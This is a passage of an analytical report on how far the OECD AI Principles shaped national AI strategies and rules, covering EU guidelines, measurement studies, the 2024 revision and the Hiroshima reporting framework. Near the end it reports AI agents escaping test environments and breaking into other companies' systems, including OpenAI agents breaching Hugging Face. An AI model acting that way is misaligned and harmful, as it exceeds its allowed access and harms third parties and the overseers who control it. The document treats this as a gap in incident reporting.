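| Israel | Policy on AI regulation and ethics, 2023 | Ethical principles that the government bases on the OECD's | Documented borrowing |
| New Zealand | Public Service AI Framework, 2025 | Principles for government agencies that draw on the OECD's values | Documented borrowing |

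The British white paper sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The first four follow the OECD's headings closely. The fifth covers the ability to challenge a harmful result, which the OECD includes under transparency. The white paper's list leaves out inclusive growth and environmental sustainability, perhaps because a financial or medical regulator would find them hard to apply.

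Britain's white paper also described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than adopting the OECD definition. It left regulators to work out the details for their own sectors. The government asked regulators to apply the principles using their existing powers and did not put the principles into law at that stage. A company's obligations therefore depended much more on its regulator than on the wording in the white paper.

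Lithuania's strategy is the hardest to attribute to the OECD. Its drafters might have seen the committee's draft, because Lithuania joined the OECD in 2018, but they could not have used the adopted text. Lithuania may have meant that its later measures draw on the Principles. Türkiye's strategy includes proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance among its principles. Both are headings in the UNESCO recommendation, so UNESCO is the more likely model for the list, though the OECD may still have influenced Türkiye's other policies.

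### The European guidelines as a rival source

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its own list of values, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD Council adopted the Principles. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group had released a draft in December 2018, while the OECD's experts were still meeting.

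Almost every OECD value has a counterpart in that list. A government that wrote "transparency, robustness and accountability" into a strategy in 2020 could have taken the words from the EU, the OECD, or both. The phrase "trustworthy AI" doesn't show which source a government used either, because it was in the title of the European draft.

NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft comparison table, shows a similar overlap across more documents. It matches NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI with related terms in the OECD Recommendation, the proposed EU AI Act, a 2020 executive order on federal use of AI, and the Blueprint.

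Distinctive headings and phrases can help to identify a policy's source. A separate heading for human agency and oversight suggests the EU guidelines, while "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" is the OECD's phrase. Even without such clues, EU influence is usually the stronger explanation for EU members, because their governments must apply EU law. Italy's AI law of September 2025 defines an AI system by referring to the EU AI Act, so the OECD's wording reached Italian law through the EU act.

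Some governments outside the EU also used the EU guidelines, though there is less reason to assume this than for member states. New Zealand's principles for trustworthy AI cite the guidelines, even though the country has no duty to follow them and had already adhered to the OECD Principles. Its later framework for public agencies draws on the OECD. Since New Zealand used both sources and could have found the same values in either, it is difficult to give one organisation sole credit.

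## How well the influence is measured, and whether the OECD committee sets the agenda

A citation or a copied phrase shows where one government found its wording, but not how far the Principles changed policy across the 48 or so adherents. Several organisations have tried to measure AI policy on that scale, but they mostly measure activity or similarity rather than influence.

### Counting initiatives

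In its first report on the Principles, in 2021, the OECD found that national AI policy was still new and that countries were at different stages, according to Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles*. In 2023 the OECD gave policy examples for all ten principles, drawn from initiatives governments had reported by May of that year. The fullest account is the OECD's 2024 report to its Council.

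By January 2024, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory listed 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them supplied by adherents and the European Union. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, and three more were developing one.

These figures show that governments are active on AI, but each government decides what to enter, and a small training course counts the same as a statute. The totals for individual principles also overlap. Adherents had reported about 290 initiatives on research, 400 on digital infrastructure and more than 200 on skills, which already add up to more than 850.

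The OECD wrote that "evidence indicates progress" on all ten principles. It was more critical about jobs, and wanted better monitoring of AI's effect on the labour market. But it did not compare adherents with other countries, or estimate what adherents would have done without the Recommendation.

The OECD also sent a questionnaire to delegates of its working party on AI in December 2023. Most described positive results from adhering to the Recommendation and a few were neutral, but the OECD does not say how many answered. For two charts on generative AI, it reports that 17 respondents chose the main opportunities and only seven chose the main risks. Yet it wrote that "most Adherents", of which there were 46, saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks. The delegates also belonged to the body responsible for the Recommendation, so they were probably less critical of it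 than outsiders would have been.

*Building Trust in AI* (Aaronson 2023), a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, provided an outside check on the database by comparing its entries with national sources. In August 2022 the database listed 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union, of which four were duplicates and about 30 were blank. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the rest. Aaronson could find only four evaluations, or 0.49 per cent of the 814, and none was completely independent. Three more were in progress. Of the other 41, 27 had no link to an evaluation and eight linked to ordinary reports. Most of the remaining six led to error pages or to government sites without the document.

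OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives had begun in 2019 and 2020, perhaps too recently to be properly evaluated, and that national contact points may lack full information from other agencies. Aaronson answered that some programmes had started decades earlier. Her count is now four years old, and the database has grown since. In 2024, however, the OECD still described mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as rare, so a database entry is weak evidence that an initiative worked, though it is good evidence that a government announced it.

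The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey that does not track OECD influence, shows a similar gap. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the index's researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a country had an active framework.

### An index of half the Principles

*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), a technical paper published in February, describes a more systematic measure. To calculate a composite score for each country, the OECD estimates missing values for 28 indicators, converts the indicators to a common scale, and then weights and adds them.

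The Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, and none for the five values. The OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier description of the project, set out a broader plan to use all ten principles and assess both how trustworthy and how innovative national policies were. The OECD also intended the Index to inform the 2024 review of the Principles, but published it 21 months after the Council had revised them.

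The values are probably missing because they are much harder to measure. Statisticians can count research papers and measure computing capacity, but they have no agreed unit for fairness or accountability. As a result, a country could do well on the Index even if its welfare agency used software that no claimant could understand or challenge.

The Index also covers only OECD members, so it leaves out adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The OECD states that the Index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation, and warns that changes in the data may affect comparisons between years. Even a perfect version would measure only the state of a country's AI policy, not how much of that policy came from the OECD. The first edition dates from 2026, so there are no scores from before the Principles to compare it with.

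### Similar strategies and different rules

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, compared the national AI strategies themselves. They searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 with a strategy. After excluding strategies that were not public or not in English, and including updated versions, they had 74 documents. They read each document and recorded whether each goal, method and endorsed principle was present.

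| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader, as a goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation, or a focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
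| Human rights, as a goal | 23 |
| National security, as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but fewer than a third make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the shared commitment to ethics is often shallow, and warn that ethical language without action could erode public trust. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a strategy can support human rights without listing them as a goal. But the method also overstates the strategies' commitment to ethics, since it counts one sentence on the subject as much as a chapter. Because the study covers only documents in English, it may also over-represent those that governments wrote partly for foreign readers, who expect the international vocabulary.

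The study shows that strategies resemble one another, but not that the OECD caused the resemblance. Proving that would require showing that governments started from different positions and moved towards the OECD text because of it. Governments may instead have responded to the same technology at the same time, or drawn on the EU or UNESCO. Faveri and Bhasin warn against mistaking coincidence for communication between governments. Only about eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 or 2018, which leaves few earlier cases for comparison.

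The African results are a reason for caution. Of the three regions Faveri and Bhasin examined, the African Union had the closest match between national and regional strategies. They cite Nigeria's 2024 strategy as an example of the shared commitment to transparency and accountability. Yet at the end of 2023, Egypt was the only African country that adhered to the OECD Recommendation. OECD ideas could have reached the others through the G20 or UNESCO, but governments clearly did not have to adhere to the Recommendation to adopt this language.

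A stronger test would compare how policy changed in countries that joined late, such as Saudi Arabia, with how it changed in similar countries that stayed out. Even then, a government might join because it had already decided to change its policy.

Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, compared rules instead of strategies. They sorted regulatory requirements by OECD principle, using 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Accountability made up more than 40 per cent of the requirements in the EU AI Act and more than 30 per cent of those in the United States. Fairness had its highest share in China, at more than 30 per cent. Inclusive growth had the lowest share overall, and even in the United States, where it was most prominent, it made up only slightly more than 10 per cent.

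The jurisdictions mostly don't agree on specific duties, however. Digital Policy Alert (2024), the research project behind the comparison, counted 744 uses of the 74 types of requirement across the seven jurisdictions. Only three types appeared in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in just one or two. On transparency, for example, one government may give people a right to information while another makes companies put watermarks on AI-generated content, so a company that sells in both places has to meet both requirements.

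This comparison helps to find differences, but it assumes the OECD's categories from the start. Chinese rules fit into them even though China is not an adherent, which suggests that the five values are broad enough to cover almost any AI regulation.

### The committee as agenda-setter

An organisation can shape policy by deciding which subjects governments discuss, even if it has little effect on the rules they write. The argument that the Digital Policy Committee does this rests on its early start, its expertise and its ability to bring governments together.

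The committee had a text ready in 2019, when G20 leaders wanted one. It can call on ONE AI, a network that had more than 400 experts in 2024, for advice on subjects from computing power to AI incidents. Aaronson criticizes the Observatory's entries but calls it the world's best source of information on public policies for AI. The Council of Europe's drafters cited the quality of the OECD's work as one reason for using its definition. The G7 turned to the OECD for help, first with a survey of the risks of generative AI in 2023 and then with a system for monitoring companies.

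But other bodies often chose the issues the committee took up. When it proposed the 2024 revision, the OECD cited the G7's priorities on disinformation and a British summit on AI safety. The committee seems better at turning existing concerns into wording that many governments can accept than at raising new ones. Its clearest success, the definition of an AI system, is an example of this.

The committee's narrow membership limits its authority. Faveri and Bhasin count 95 countries with AI strategies, about twice the number that adhere to the Principles, and most of the world's population lives outside the OECD. The OECD replies that any country can apply to adhere and that the G20 has endorsed principles drawn from its text. It has also combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members include countries outside the OECD. These steps bring the Principles to more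 countries, but a non-member that adheres later accepts a text that others negotiated and has no vote in the Council that adopts revisions.

Adherents complain that the Principles are vague. In the OECD's questionnaire, the main difficulty they reported was turning the values into practical measures. The OECD defends the general wording as flexible enough to survive changes in the technology, and it offers more detailed help separately, including a catalogue of over 700 tools for making AI trustworthy. Fritz and Giardini partly accept this defence because they think international agreement on AI rules requires general wording. The catalogue may help a bank test its credit model for bias, but the bank still has to consult national law to learn how much bias is allowed.

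A related weakness is that the OECD does not enforce the Principles and leaves governments to evaluate themselves. Its best answer is that countries have begun "codifying OECD AI Principles into binding, AI-specific legislative and regulatory frameworks". If so, national regulators can provide the enforcement that the OECD lacks. Judging by the laws themselves, this claim is hard to support for safety.

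The 2024 revision also weakened some of the wording, changing the 2019 text's reference to risks of "bias" to "harmful bias". The OECD explained that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The change has a good technical reason, because a medical model that treats men and women differently may be more accurate for both. However, it also lets a developer dispute whether a known bias does any harm.

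The change to transparency is harder to defend. Under the 2019 Principles, AI actors should enable people affected by a system to understand its outcome. Under the 2024 text, they should provide an explanation only "where feasible and useful", and the text does not specify who decides what is useful. The OECD presented its changes to this principle as clarifications. They do make the text more specific about what AI actors should disclose, but a company whose model is hard to explain now has an excuse it lacked under the original wording.

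### Safety and the most advanced systems

The revision was stronger on safety. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms that allow people to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD proposed this in response to discussions about humans losing control of AI, which it described as a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Similar provisions from NIST and Japan predate the revision, so the committee was not the first to raise the issue.

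The provision asks only that shutdown be possible. It does not tell a developer how to test a shutdown mechanism, what level of risk should trigger it, or who should make the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, from the American advocacy group the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), goes further. It recommends human oversight with a "Termination Obligation", a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control.

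Even before the revision, several adherents doubted that the Principles were enough for advanced AI, and in their questionnaire answers they called for additional measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems, the most capable models available, and stressed the need for better methods of checking them. Adherents widely saw governing advanced AI as the most important and urgent policy priority.

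Events in 2026 made these doubts more pressing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, breaking out of test environments and into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The OECD provision would encourage a developer to keep the ability to stop such an agent, but would not oblige the developer to report the breach or let anyone else examine it. The OECD has since discussed such escapes in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, again after others had drawn attention to the problem.

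The OECD's most concrete work on advanced AI is the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which companies publicly report how they manage risk. It began with the G7, which in 2023, under Japan's presidency, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 then called on the OECD to develop ways to monitor how organisations apply the code.

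The framework opened in February 2025 and attracted 25 reports that year. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* gives preliminary findings from 20 organisations, whose approaches to identifying risk generally matched frameworks such as the OECD's own Principles, though this is another case of resemblance. On 28 May the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which is simpler and is meant to attract smaller firms. Many questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers to make companies easier to compare.

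Thirty-one organisations reported between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The new version includes direct questions about agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. That is worrying because an agent that is harmless in a chat window can do serious damage once it has a company's passwords.

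These reports give outsiders information that the Principles alone would not have produced. But companies volunteer for the exercise and describe their own practices, so the results share the main weakness of the OECD's policy database. Organisations that take part are probably more careful than those that don't. The OECD notes that ministers at a GPAI meeting listed wider participation among their priorities.

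The framework could also make binding rules easier to follow. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 per cent of the framework's questions concern matters the EU regime covers, and 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork for a public report, but the legal duty comes from the EU.

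So far, no binding safety rule can be traced to the committee. The OECD's examples of the Principles being turned into law included a Canadian bill, the proposed EU AI Act and NIST's framework. The Canadian bill might have become a documented case, since its companion document acknowledged that it was aligned with the Principles, but it lapsed in January 2025. The EU AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems, which resembles principle 1.5, but it also requires checks before those systems go on sale, which the Principles do not mention. Most of the Act's definition of an AI system demonstrably comes from the OECD, but EU legislators wrote its safety requirements.
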